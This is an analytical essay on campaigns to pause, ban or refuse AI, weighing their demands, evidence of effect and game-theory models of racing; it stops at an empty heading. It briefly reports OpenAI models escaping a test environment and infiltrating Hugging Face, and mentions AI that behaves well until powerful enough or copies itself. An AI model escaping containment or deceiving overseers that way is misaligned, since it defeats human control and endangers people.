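# Campaigns to Pause, Ban or Refuse AI: The Arguments and the Evidence on Whether They Work

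## What campaigners ask for and how success can be judged

AI companies train each new generation of general-purpose models on more computing power than the last. Since 2023, a loose collection of campaigners has tried to slow this down or end it. Some ask the companies to stop training for a while, some ask governments to outlaw the most capable systems or block new data centers, and some decline to use AI themselves. Many of them dislike being called "anti-AI". When the newsletter Transformer published *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* in November 2025, supporters of the group PauseAI complained in the comments that they oppose artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do) and not AI as such, and the newsletter added a clarification. The success of each demand has to be judged separately, because each requires different people to act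 and has its own test of compliance.

### The demands

The campaign in its present form began in March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on large-scale technological risks. FLI called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key actor, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Only a handful of companies could train such models, so few had to comply. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI staff suggested using the amount of computation in a training run to judge how powerful a system was, and said that other research and products already on sale could continue. They also admitted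 that the governance measures they hoped for would take longer than six months, but left it a bit unclear what should happen once those months had passed.

PauseAI, a network of local groups that the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, asks for a pause with no fixed end date. PauseAI (2024) wants nobody to train general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Individual countries could start right away, but PauseAI doesn't expect any company or country to give up its advantage for long while others carry on. So states would have to sign a treaty and set up an agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to approve large training runs and new releases. The rule would cover a model if it had more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), if its training took more than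 10^25 arithmetic operations, or if it was expected to be more capable than GPT-4. Inspectors would look for violations by tracking chips, monitoring energy use and visiting data centers. PauseAI adds that the problem of controlling such systems may have no solution, in which case nobody should ever train them.

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* also describes a shortcut through the supply chain. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips for large training runs, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs. PauseAI argues that if any one of the three stopped, the whole industry would have to stop.

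Stop the AI Race, which the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi founded, asks for much less. It wants the chief executive of every major laboratory to promise publicly to pause frontier development (work on the most capable models) if every other major laboratory credibly does the same. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, gave that wording as a reason for joining the group's July march, because somebody could conceivably meet the demand. An executive only has to make a public statement to comply, and no laboratory has to stop work unless the others do too. This condition is meant to address the worry in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that no single laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

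People disagree about who has met even this simple demand. The Anthropic Institute, an arm of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that it expects the company would slow down or pause if other leading developers did too and there were systems to verify it. Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, objected that expecting is not committing, so whether Anthropic has complied depends on whether a stated expectation is enough.

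A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, would require government action. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* has collected more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories want a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". On paper this is narrower than PauseAI's demand, because companies could keep training models better than today's as long as they fell short of superintelligence. In practice the difference may disappear, because nobody can inspect a superintelligence before it exists, and treaty drafters therefore rely on things that inspectors can count.

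*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposed an international body that would enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict some research. Scher drew on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appears on protesters' placards. He acknowledged that verification would be hard, particularly when inspectors had to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

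Two other groups that fear AGI or superintelligence differ from PauseAI mostly in method. Stop AI wants a ban on AGI, and its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. According to PauseAI, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. ControlAI, an offshoot of the AI startup Conjecture, lobbies legislators and holds no demonstrations. Transformer considers its most notable achievement to be a statement on AI's extinction risk signed by British MPs and Lords.

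Data centers give campaigners a more tangible target. In *Tell the Government to stop dirty data centres*, the British environmental charity Global Action Plan asks the ministers for energy and technology, Ed Miliband and Liz Kendall, for a moratorium on AI data centers until the government can address climate and community concerns. The charity says developers have requested 50 gigawatts of grid connections, 5 gigawatts more than Britain's peak winter demand. Anyone who reads planning decisions could check whether a moratorium was being followed, but a company could obey it and still train its next model abroad.

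Refusal means declining on principle to use, build or cooperate with AI. A person can do this alone, by closing an account or turning down a job, without any minister or chief executive having to act. Refusers can also put pressure on a particular company by organizing a boycott. QuitGPT, one of the groups in Trazzi's March 2026 coalition, asks ChatGPT's users to join one.

Some statements resemble a call for a pause without being one. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out, the signatories did not ask anyone to stop. The government could therefore do everything they asked without AI development ever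 slowing down.

Groups also change their demands. In March 2026 Trazzi wanted chief executives to state whether they would stop if all the others did. By July he wanted them to commit to stopping, on a condition that now included China. In September he called on San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause within the city. *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026), published by zougla.gr, reported that about 150 people outside OpenAI's headquarters called in November for a US-China treaty banning superintelligence. Each demand may have suited the circumstances at the time, but any judgement of whether Stop the AI Race succeeded has to specify which of the four it is assessing.

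### Extinction and present harms

Two sets of worries motivate these demands. At the march in March, Trazzi told reporters that AI which can automate AI research and improve itself could lead to human extinction, according to Futurism. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, an account of a PauseAI UK demonstration in late 2026, quotes three marchers, all of whom mentioned extinction.

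Pull the Plug bases its campaign on harms that people can already point to. Frieda Lurken, who had earlier helped to start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, founded it in Britain at the end of 2025. They want legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would decide how AI develops. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* describes the march that Pull the Plug and PauseAI held together in London in February 2026, with about 300 people at its peak. An illustrator had made a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". Others had come because of data centers' water use. Outside Meta's offices, the crowd shouted that it did not trust technology companies with its jobs, data or children.

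Progressive critics, meaning writers, scholars and organizers on the left who criticize the AI industry, also argue mostly from present harms and from the power of the companies that cause them. They are divided over a pause. People's arguments don't always predict which campaigns they support. Émile Torres, for example, is one of the best-known critics of the AI safety movement but has appeared on Stop AI's podcast and posed in its T-shirt.

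Many campaigners see no need to choose between the two sides. Lurken told Transformer that both have good points, and FLI wrote in 2023 that work on present harms and work on future ones are not mutually exclusive. Joint campaigns have since become common. FLI, ControlAI and PauseAI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The listed partners in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a US protest of October 2026, include Trazzi's group, a nurses' union and the climate activists of the Sunrise Movement. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Trazzi quotes, described the participants in Stop the AI Race's July march as half from the AI safety world and half from "random anti-data-center-type groups".

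Members of such a coalition can agree on a slogan more easily than on the result they want. If every laboratory stopped training larger models, the image generators that worry illustrators would stay on sale. If Britain stopped building data centers, the companies that Trazzi fears would barely be affected. Pull the Plug demands a vote by a citizens' assembly, so it would presumably have to count the vote as a success even if the assembly listened to the experts and chose more AI, as it might.

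### Four levels of success

A campaign can succeed at four levels. Attention, such as press coverage, signatures and street protests, is the easiest to achieve. The second level is a change in attitudes, when more people support a halt or existing supporters give it more weight when they vote (political scientists call this weight salience). The third is a change in decisions, such as a company delaying a model or a government passing a law. The fourth and hardest is slowing AI development, so that more capable systems arrive later than they otherwise would have.

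PauseAI expects to reach these levels roughly in order. Protests raise awareness and support and bring in recruits, and journalists cover even small ones because the subject is fairly new. The recruits lobby politicians, who eventually feel responsible enough to open treaty negotiations. But PauseAI also says that the public is already on its side, and that the obstacles are competition between companies and between countries, and a lack of urgency. If that is right, winning over more people won't do much by itself, and the hard step is turning attitudes into decisions.

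Announcements by executives are hard to classify. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described how the four biggest laboratories all endorsed slower development within nine hours on a Saturday in September 2026. That is a change in what powerful people say, but it makes sense to count it as a changed decision only once a company has bound itself to something outsiders can check or has halted a training run.

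A campaign can win attention without slowing AI development, as the 2023 letter did. More than 30,000 people signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) listed what had happened since, including congressional hearings, emergency White House meetings and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law. But the laboratories had not paused. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop them, and The Decoder reported that he still considered it a success. His colleague Anthony Aguirre was by then talking about "slowing down" AI, which Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) called a subtle reframing of the original goal.

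Tegmark has a good case as far as attention goes. But organizers could never fail if they could replace their demand with a more modest aim afterwards, so it is fairer to judge them by the demand they published. PauseAI has at least been open about having two goals. It campaigns for a pause because a movement needs one clear demand, but it sees its real work as building an organized constituency for AI safety. That constituency would be worth something to PauseAI even without a pause, but it should be counted as a change in attitudes rather than a slowdown in AI development.

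### The counterfactual problem

A company that pauses after a protest might have paused anyway. On 11 July 2026 a crowd in the low hundreds marched from OpenAI's San Francisco office to Anthropic's, and later that month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused its own testing. The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* (2026) gives a much more obvious cause than the march: two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Altman said the pause lasted while OpenAI improved the security of that environment. It was also a pause in testing, whereas the marchers wanted a commitment about developing new frontier models.

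Sometimes executives prompt protests, rather than the reverse. Stop the AI Race held a rally on 17 September 2026, which Trazzi had called because Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just asked for government help in pacing AI. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) puts attendance at about two dozen.

Other cases are harder to dismiss. PauseAI UK notes that Google DeepMind did not give the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. The company did give the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro, a couple of months after an open letter that PauseAI UK lists in its record of the year. A change that fits the complaint this closely is better evidence of influence than a pause that merely follows a march. But the institute may have been pressing for access itself, or Google may have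 planned the change all along. Testimony or documents on why Google changed course would help show whether the campaign mattered, as would a comparison with a similar company that campaigners had left alone.

The same problem makes some criticism of campaigns unfair. Rapid AI progress since 2023 doesn't prove that campaigns had no effect, because progress might have been faster without them. Years of warnings may also have made executives more willing to pause once something did go wrong, an effect that would be very hard to detect.

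Some kinds of evidence are better suited to this than others. Arguments can expose a weak step in a theory of change (the steps by which a campaign expects its actions to produce the result it wants), but they can't establish how often that step succeeds in practice. Historical cases can show that a result is possible. PauseAI cites the treaties on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and FLI cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on limits to experiments with recombinant DNA. But campaigners naturally pick successes, so their examples are little help in estimating the odds. Surveys measure attitudes better than they measure how much the issue matters to people. PauseAI cites polls in which 64% to 69% of Americans favor a pause, but such majorities have not produced one.

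Experimenters can estimate what would have happened without a protest or message by showing it to some people at random and not to others, then comparing the two groups. They usually measure attitudes, often over a short period, since nobody can assign treaties at random. For actual decisions by companies and governments, the only evidence comes from campaign records, in which each event happened once and usually had several possible causes.

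## The strategic arguments for and against demanding a halt

In December 2022, three months before the Future of Life Institute's letter, the researcher Katja Grace noticed that the people around her who feared extinction from AI hardly ever talked about stopping it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) described colleagues who had worked for about 15 years on designing a perfectly benevolent superintelligence and had more or less given up, but still thought it delusional to ask everyone to stop building a dangerous one. She wasn't sure that slowing AI would work, but she objected to the double standard of working hard on enormous difficulties in safety research while treating political difficulties that might be no larger as a reason not to start.

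Campaigners have since built a fuller case. They argue that a demand anyone can understand attracts supporters, who give politicians a reason to act. Politicians then use their control over the chip supply to enforce a halt, which gives researchers and legislators time. Campaigners also expect the demand to make milder rules look moderate. Any of these steps can fail independently of the others.

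### From slogan to time

"Pause AI" is easier to campaign on than a set of policy options because it is short and hard to misread. "Align AI" needs a long explanation, and "regulate AI" covers rules that would contradict one another. Demanding a pause also shifts the burden of proof to companies, which would have to show that a system was safe before training it. But supporters of the slogan may agree on little else, as in 2023, when they disagreed about what should follow the proposed six-month pause. A short slogan is also easy for others to adopt. If a president whom half the country detests took up "pause AI", that half might start defending AI companies out of spite. Advocates can't control who uses the slogan, but they try to reduce this risk by recruiting across party lines early, which probably helps a bit.

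Supporters matter because persuading politicians is often not enough to make them act. A member of the European Parliament might believe most of a good briefing on catastrophic risk and still do nothing. Opposing an industry that her government is courting would do her some immediate political harm, none of her voters has written to her about it, and if she turns out to be wrong, she will be wrong alone. Another briefing won't change that, but several hundred letters might. PauseAI partly concedes this point. It names politicians' lack of information as the core problem, but says that even well-informed politicians might not want to slow AI in their own country.

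This step is weaker because most of the companies that matter are American or Chinese, and a letter-writer in Leeds or Brisbane votes in neither country. PauseAI replies that small groups of countries often start treaties, which others then join. But this treaty would do little until the United States and China, which have the most to give up, had joined it.

Asking for a halt may also help people who want milder rules, since compulsory audits look like a compromise next to a ban. Some advocates came to this view after California's SB 1047, a fairly light bill that would have required safety plans and outside audits for the largest models. AI companies fought it and the governor vetoed it in 2024. These advocates reason that if moderate demands gain them nothing, they may as well ask for more and try to widen the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support without seeming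 extreme. Asking for a halt could also hurt moderates, if voters associate people who want audits with protesters who block doorways. Researchers call both results radical flank effects, and reasoning alone can't show which to expect.

A government could enforce a halt through the supply of AI chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, that a handful of suppliers provide the special memory and lithography machines, and that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. PauseAI wants to use this bottleneck as a shortcut to a halt by lobbying Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, along with the governments that have leverage over them. But PauseAI overstates what a stoppage would do. If all three companies shut down, no new chips would arrive, but the ones already in data centers could go on training models, and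 Barnett considers those considerably harder to track than new ones. The bottleneck mostly helps to limit growth in the number of chips, and a halt would still need inspectors in the data centers.

All of this effort is meant to gain time for learning to control systems smarter than people and for writing decent laws about them. Nobody knows how long either will take. Critics often say that a pause would only postpone the problem by a few years. Grace thinks this reflects a bad habit of treating any delay that isn't permanent as no delay at all. As a hypothetical example, suppose the safety work needs anywhere from two to twelve years, with every length equally likely, and dangerous systems are five years away. The chance of finishing in time is then 30%. A three-year pause raises it to 60%, provided that the researchers keep working at the same rate.

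### What would happen during the pause

That proviso was one of the main disputes in September 2023, when the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about extinction risks, held a debate week on pausing AI. The participants mostly agreed that advanced AI was dangerous, but disagreed about what a pause meant and whether it would help. Rob Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, endorsed David Manheim's position that "we absolutely cannot delay responding" and that the aim should be a multilateral agreement covering countries and international corporations. Nora Belrose (2023) disagreed, arguing in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a global pause was unlikely ever to happen and would do more harm than good if it did.

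Belrose expected a pause to send alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) into a "winter". Without new systems to test, plausible but false ideas would become accepted because no experiment could refute them. She thought this had happened before, and that early theorists had misled the field with bad analogies. The usual reply is that researchers could still study existing models during a pause on training, and there is plenty about those models that nobody understands. I think most readers would find that reply good enough for a pause of a year or two. It gets weaker the longer the pause lasts, particularly if the systems people fear work differently from the ones they can study.

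Another argument against a pause is that it could create an overhang of unused computing power and ideas. If governments cap the size of training runs, researchers may still find more efficient methods and factories may still make more chips. When the cap is lifted, someone could combine all of this in one run, and capability may jump further in a month than it otherwise would have in a year. A pause could therefore make the dangerous moment more sudden. One proposed fix is to raise the cap in small scheduled steps rather than all at once. Another is to restrict research as well. Barnett thinks governments would need some research restrictions anyway if they wanted a pause to last more than a few months.

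But restricting research raises Belrose's other objection. She feared that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would increase the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny, which she counts as an existential risk in its own right. The regime that Barnett describes gives this fear some basis. It would gather all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored sites, might include regular interviews with researchers about their work, and in extreme cases might need military force against violators. He mentions the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection of each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust, and neither became a world government. That precedent is somewhat reassuring while large training runs need thousands of chips in one building, but it would be much less so if a dangerous model could be trained on a gaming computer.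 So the more thoroughly campaigners deal with overhang, the more they need to explain to critics like Belrose who could end the restrictions and how.

Some defenders of a pause saw a national or temporary one as a stop-gap on the way to a global agreement. Belrose replied that calling it a stop-gap doesn't guarantee an agreement, and asked whether the pause would be worse than none at all if no agreement followed. Campaigners ought to have an answer, because that outcome is likely. If a six-month pause in one country led to no agreement, that country would give up some of its lead for very little benefit.

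These points rest on a disagreement about whether restraint is normal. Belrose noted that societies don't pause most new technologies, so pause advocates bear the burden of proof. Grace had earlier concluded that restraint is ordinary. By her account, US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year, and countries have mostly refrained from human cloning without any explicit agreement to do so. Her examples show that people do give up valuable technologies out of caution, but it is less clear whether they would give up one that also promises military power.

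### What campaigners could lose

Campaigners lose trust when their warnings come too early. The 2023 letter and PauseAI both set their limit at GPT-4, and companies have since released far more capable models without a catastrophe on the scale campaigners fear. Neither had predicted disaster from the very next model, but some people will remember it that way. This problem is hard to avoid if Barnett is right that there will be no clear sign before it is too late, because anyone who warns in time will seem premature for a while and may look the same as someone who is wrong. Campaigners who ask for the capacity to stop AI development lose less credibility when a year passes without disaster than those who name a date.

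Another worry is that demanding a halt could lose safety advocates their access to AI companies. In 2022 Grace listed arguments against slowing AI that Scott Alexander had collected, including that agitating for it would betray friends in AI companies whose goodwill kept safety on the agenda there. People who test models also depend on companies for access. Advocates of public pressure reply that this dependence is a problem, because people who need a company's permission to do their jobs are slow to criticize it. They point to animal welfare campaigns, in which activists who break into farms seem to make the people negotiating welfare pledges more welcome. The early access that Google DeepMind gave the UK AI Security Institute after an open letter may be an example from AI, but it is a single case, and the institute has government backing.

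Even some people who favor a halt worry about regulatory capture, with campaigners supplying the political force and more experienced operators deciding how it is used. Their example is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress set up in 1887 to protect the public from the railroads. On one reading of its history, the railroads learned to use it against competitors. In AI, a mass movement might win a permit system for large training runs. The leading companies might then form a safety consortium, get its members onto the panel that issues permits, deny permits to everybody else, and continue their own work under an exemption for "safety research".

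One reply is that even this outcome would leave fewer companies racing than no rules at all. That is only partly convincing, because the remaining companies would be richer, better connected and harder to regulate a second time. A better reply is that people angry about AI will probably act on that anger whether or not anyone organizes them, and a movement with one specific demand is harder to redirect than one without. The wording of the demand also matters, because a limit on computing power that applies to everyone is harder for a consortium to exploit than a rule that lets approved experts continue. Private diplomacy is harder to capture, but it doesn't prompt constituents to write to their parliamentarians.

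### Rivals, cheating and a two-developer game

Politicians most readily object that rivals would gain ground. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, answered the 2025 superintelligence statement by pointing to China, where Alibaba's chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. A country might also sign a treaty and cheat. Barnett notes that states could stockpile chips before a ban or keep them in military data centers closed to inspectors. But cheating might be hard to hide, because a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, and so few people can advance the field that a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret program unnoticed.

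Whether the rival objection is decisive depends on what each side would gain by racing alone, as a small game shows. Two developers each choose to pause or race. Winning the race is worth 10, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. If either races, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that hits both. If both pause, they develop AI slowly and safely and get 5 each. The numbers are invented, and only the order of the resulting payoffs matters. The table gives one developer's average payoff for two levels of harm from a catastrophe.

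| This developer | The rival | Catastrophe costs 10 | Catastrophe costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 5 | 5 |
| Races | Pauses | 6 | 4 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 0 |
| Pauses | Races | −2 | −4 |

When the loss from a catastrophe is 10, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer does better by racing whether its rival pauses (6 against 5) or races (2 against −2). Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 5 if both paused.

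The game changes type when the loss from a catastrophe passes 15. At a loss of 20, for example, a developer facing a paused rival does better by pausing too (5 against 4). This is an assurance game, in which each side wants to pause if it is sure the other will. Racing is still the better choice against a rival that races, so two developers that each fear the other will race can end up racing although neither wants to. With these numbers, a developer does better by pausing only if it thinks the rival is more than 80% likely to pause.

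Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, gave a reason to think the real situation is closer to the second game. One side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of this one may be the AI itself. A government that believed this would see much less point in building it first.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the conditional promise that Stop the AI Race wants from executives is worth little by itself, because whoever breaks it raises their payoff from 5 to 6. If the rival would notice in time and resume racing, the cheat ends up with 2, so a better than one-in-four chance of timely detection is enough to make keeping the promise the better choice. A fine or boycott that reduced a lone racer's payoff by more than 1 would have the same effect. Campaigners can therefore help without convincing any executive about extinction, if they can make breaking the promise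 less rewarding than keeping it.

A conditional promise is much more useful in the assurance game, because it protects the promiser from being the only one to pause and neither side gains by breaking it. Some checking is still necessary, since a developer who privately puts the loss at 10 would make the same promise as one who puts it at 20. A pause is also harder to coordinate among more developers. If a laboratory has four major rivals and needs to be 80% sure that all of them will stop, each must be about 95% likely to do so, assuming they decide independently.

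### A model of a superintelligence moratorium

Roussel and colleagues built a more detailed version with two states, a leader and a laggard, which each choose to race or pause. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. If the winner loses control, both states get 1 − C, where C is the harm from losing control. The winner has a 15% chance of losing control if it raced and no chance if it paused. Racing gives a state a speed advantage, and the value of that advantage depends on the amount of luck in the contest (σ, or sigma).

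A state facing a paused rival does better to pause as well when

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

Here s is the safety level of a racing state (0.85), L is the chance that this state would lose if both followed the same policy, and B, the boost from racing, is (1 − s) divided by σ. A second threshold applies when the rival is racing:

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

If two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with little luck (σ = 0.1), racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The formulas then give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, which the paper calls Trust. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. This resembles one of Grace's examples of coordination without a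 treaty, in which almost nobody eats sand because everybody can see it's a bad idea.

The paper also describes an outcome called Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard keeps racing. Critics of a unilateral American pause have this outcome in mind. In an example where the leader would win an even contest 88% of the time, Subversion occurs when C is between roughly 1.4 and 3.6, and it disappears once the laggard fears an accident enough.

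These thresholds look surprisingly low. Anyone who thinks human extinction is ten times as bad as winning is good should apparently stop at once, even if no one else does. This result depends partly on several assumptions.

Most importantly, a state that "pauses" in this model stays in the contest, and in the even case it still wins 18% of the time against a racing rival. When both pause, one of them still gets superintelligence safely, which is worth 0.5 to each on average. A true ban would remove that prize. If a mutual halt were worth no more to a state than losing safely, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 5.7.

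The 15% figure also sets both the risk of racing and the speed gained by racing. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes, which is a fairly loose basis for an exact figure. If the risk were 5% and racing still brought the same boost, the two thresholds would be about 6.8 and 32. Governments that think the danger is real but small may well be in that position.

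More luck in the contest makes pausing easier. At σ = 0.2 the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but someone always wins in their equations, so σ looks more like uncertainty about who will win. A smaller advantage for the winner also makes pausing easier. With W at 0.7 and little luck, both states race only when C is below about 0.8.

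Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications, such as a single round of play, two players, and states that each act as one person and face no elections. Their paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban in question. These limitations don't make the algebra wrong, and the model is a good answer to the claim that racing is always in a state's interest. But it can't show that current governments are above the thresholds, and the paper describes the room for a moratorium as currently limited.

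Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and President Biden's executive order on AI safety as evidence that leaders are becoming more afraid of losing control. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend doesn't run in only one direction. Still, the model suggests that campaigners should try to make leaders take the harm from losing control more seriously, or support verification that would let two wary governments trust each other. Talk of a winner-takes-all race works against them because it raises the threshold that leaders need to cross.

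### Campaigning now or later

If fear of AI is likely to grow, campaigners could wait until it does before demanding a halt. Some critics would go further and delay a pause until just before superintelligence, when safety researchers would have the most relevant systems to study, but that would require knowing when superintelligence is about to arrive.

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments may no longer be able to restrain AI by the time they want to. He assumes a regime that bans training runs above a set amount of computing power, and lists 15 developments that could make it unworkable. He calls four reversible: methods of fooling the monitors on chips, the political influence of AI companies, states' refusal to accept inspection, and a lack of credible punishment for violators. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse. Two are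 research advances, such as more efficient algorithms, which people can't unlearn. The other three are building a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing one, and releasing a model that can survive and copy itself without human help.

Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would need about 1.2 × 10^23 in four years. At the high end, the requirement would fall that far in just over a year. A limit that covers only giant data centers now would therefore have to cover much smaller ones later, and enforcement would become steadily more intrusive.

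A halt would be harder to enforce once a dangerous model existed, because enforcers would have to police its use as well as the training of new models. Running a model is far easier than training one. A few chips can be enough, and the files for the largest openly available models take up around a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Nobody has a way to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone.

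Political support for a halt may be strongest after something has gone wrong, when technical control may already be weaker. Waiting might not build support either. Barnett expects people to depend more on AI and companies to lobby harder, though he allows that job losses or misuse could increase support for a halt.

His argument supports starting early, but it doesn't by itself support demanding a halt today. He recommends tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, developing ways to monitor them, requiring companies to report capabilities and incidents, and talking to China. A government could do all of this while still hoping never to pause. Demanding a halt might help campaigners win these measures, as the Overton argument suggests. But it might also lead a minister who would have funded chip tracking to back away because tracking now looks like the first step to a ban. I don't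 know of any evidence that settles this, and the answer probably differs between countries.

### Building a ban on accidents or on job losses

Some philosophers have asked whether campaigners should want AI to hurt someone, if most people won't support a ban until it does. The dispute began with Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, describe the three as arguing that safety work that prevents small accidents may raise the risk of a final one, because it removes the warnings that could lead to a ban on dangerous research. On this view, it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win the ban.

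Sterri and Skjelbred object on moral grounds that the plan makes serious harm to actual people more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They also doubt that it would work. Companies can present a small accident as a technical glitch and fix it, while a huge one may come too late. There may be no accident at all if a dangerous system behaves well until it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to.

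The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 showed that warnings do sometimes come, but OpenAI paused its testing only while it improved security, and no ban followed. This fits the prediction that a company will treat an accident as something to repair, but it is only a partial test, and a worse accident might have a different effect.

It seems to me that the moral objection applies to letting accidents happen, not to preparing for them. A group can support every sensible precaution and still keep a draft law, a list of sympathetic legislators and a few thousand volunteers ready for when the precautions fail. The group would give up whatever extra support the prevented accidents would have brought, but it would avoid the practical problem, raised by Sterri and Skjelbred, that people who did nothing to stop a disaster are not very convincing when they complain about it afterwards.

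Sterri and Skjelbred propose using job losses to build support for the ban. If AI displaced workers quickly, unions and threatened small businesses would have a reason to oppose frontier research, and the labor movement can organize across borders in a way that a small group of AI safety experts can't. Mass unemployment is also harder to dismiss as a glitch. But it would have to come fast, because when jobs disappear slowly, some workers find new ones, governments placate the rest with small concessions, and people blame themselves for not retraining. So in the short run, Sterri and Skjelbred suggest supporting faster automation and opposing policies that soften its effects, such as labor protections and a universal basic income.

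Sterri and Skjelbred admit that their plan is ethically dubious, but they consider it better than allowing accidents, because societies generally accept that firms may replace workers with machines. They also warn that skilled people who lost their jobs might misuse AI to commit atrocities, and that tension between states might raise the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Desperate voters might also turn to authoritarian leaders, which would make it harder to get the cooperation a global ban needs. And the plan needs two groups, one to speed up automation and one to lead the revolt against it, which would have to coordinate in secret. Sterri and Skjelbred say it is an open question whether this is feasible.

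Another difficulty is that dangerous systems might arrive before mass unemployment does. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will want to see profitable products first, so widespread automation should come before models that could cause extinction. That's plausible, but AI companies can also automate their own research, which Barnett regards as one of the main routes to a dangerous model. This could happen while most offices still make little use of AI, and Sterri and Skjelbred themselves say that businesses have been slow to adopt it so far.

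I think the more serious problem is what workers would ask for. Somebody who has lost a job to AI wants limits on its use, compensation or a new job. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that banning only deployment would be dangerous, because research could continue during the ban and many powerful systems would arrive at once when it was lifted. But an angry labor movement might accept a deployment ban, and a government under pressure would find it easier to grant than a treaty on research. Pull the Plug and PauseAI can march together without agreeing on which ban to demand, but a union negotiating a law would have to choose, and its members would have little reason to hold out for a ban on research.

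## Refusing to use AI versus engaging with it

Unions can negotiate over AI, but their members can also refuse to use it, as can any individual user. Refusers mean different things by refusal. Library Learning Space (2025), a website for librarians, describes a spectrum from never using AI tools, through avoiding them where possible, to only rejecting the idea that AI is inevitable. Critics who prefer engagement share most of the refusers' complaints about the industry but doubt that abstaining will change it.

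### What refusers withhold

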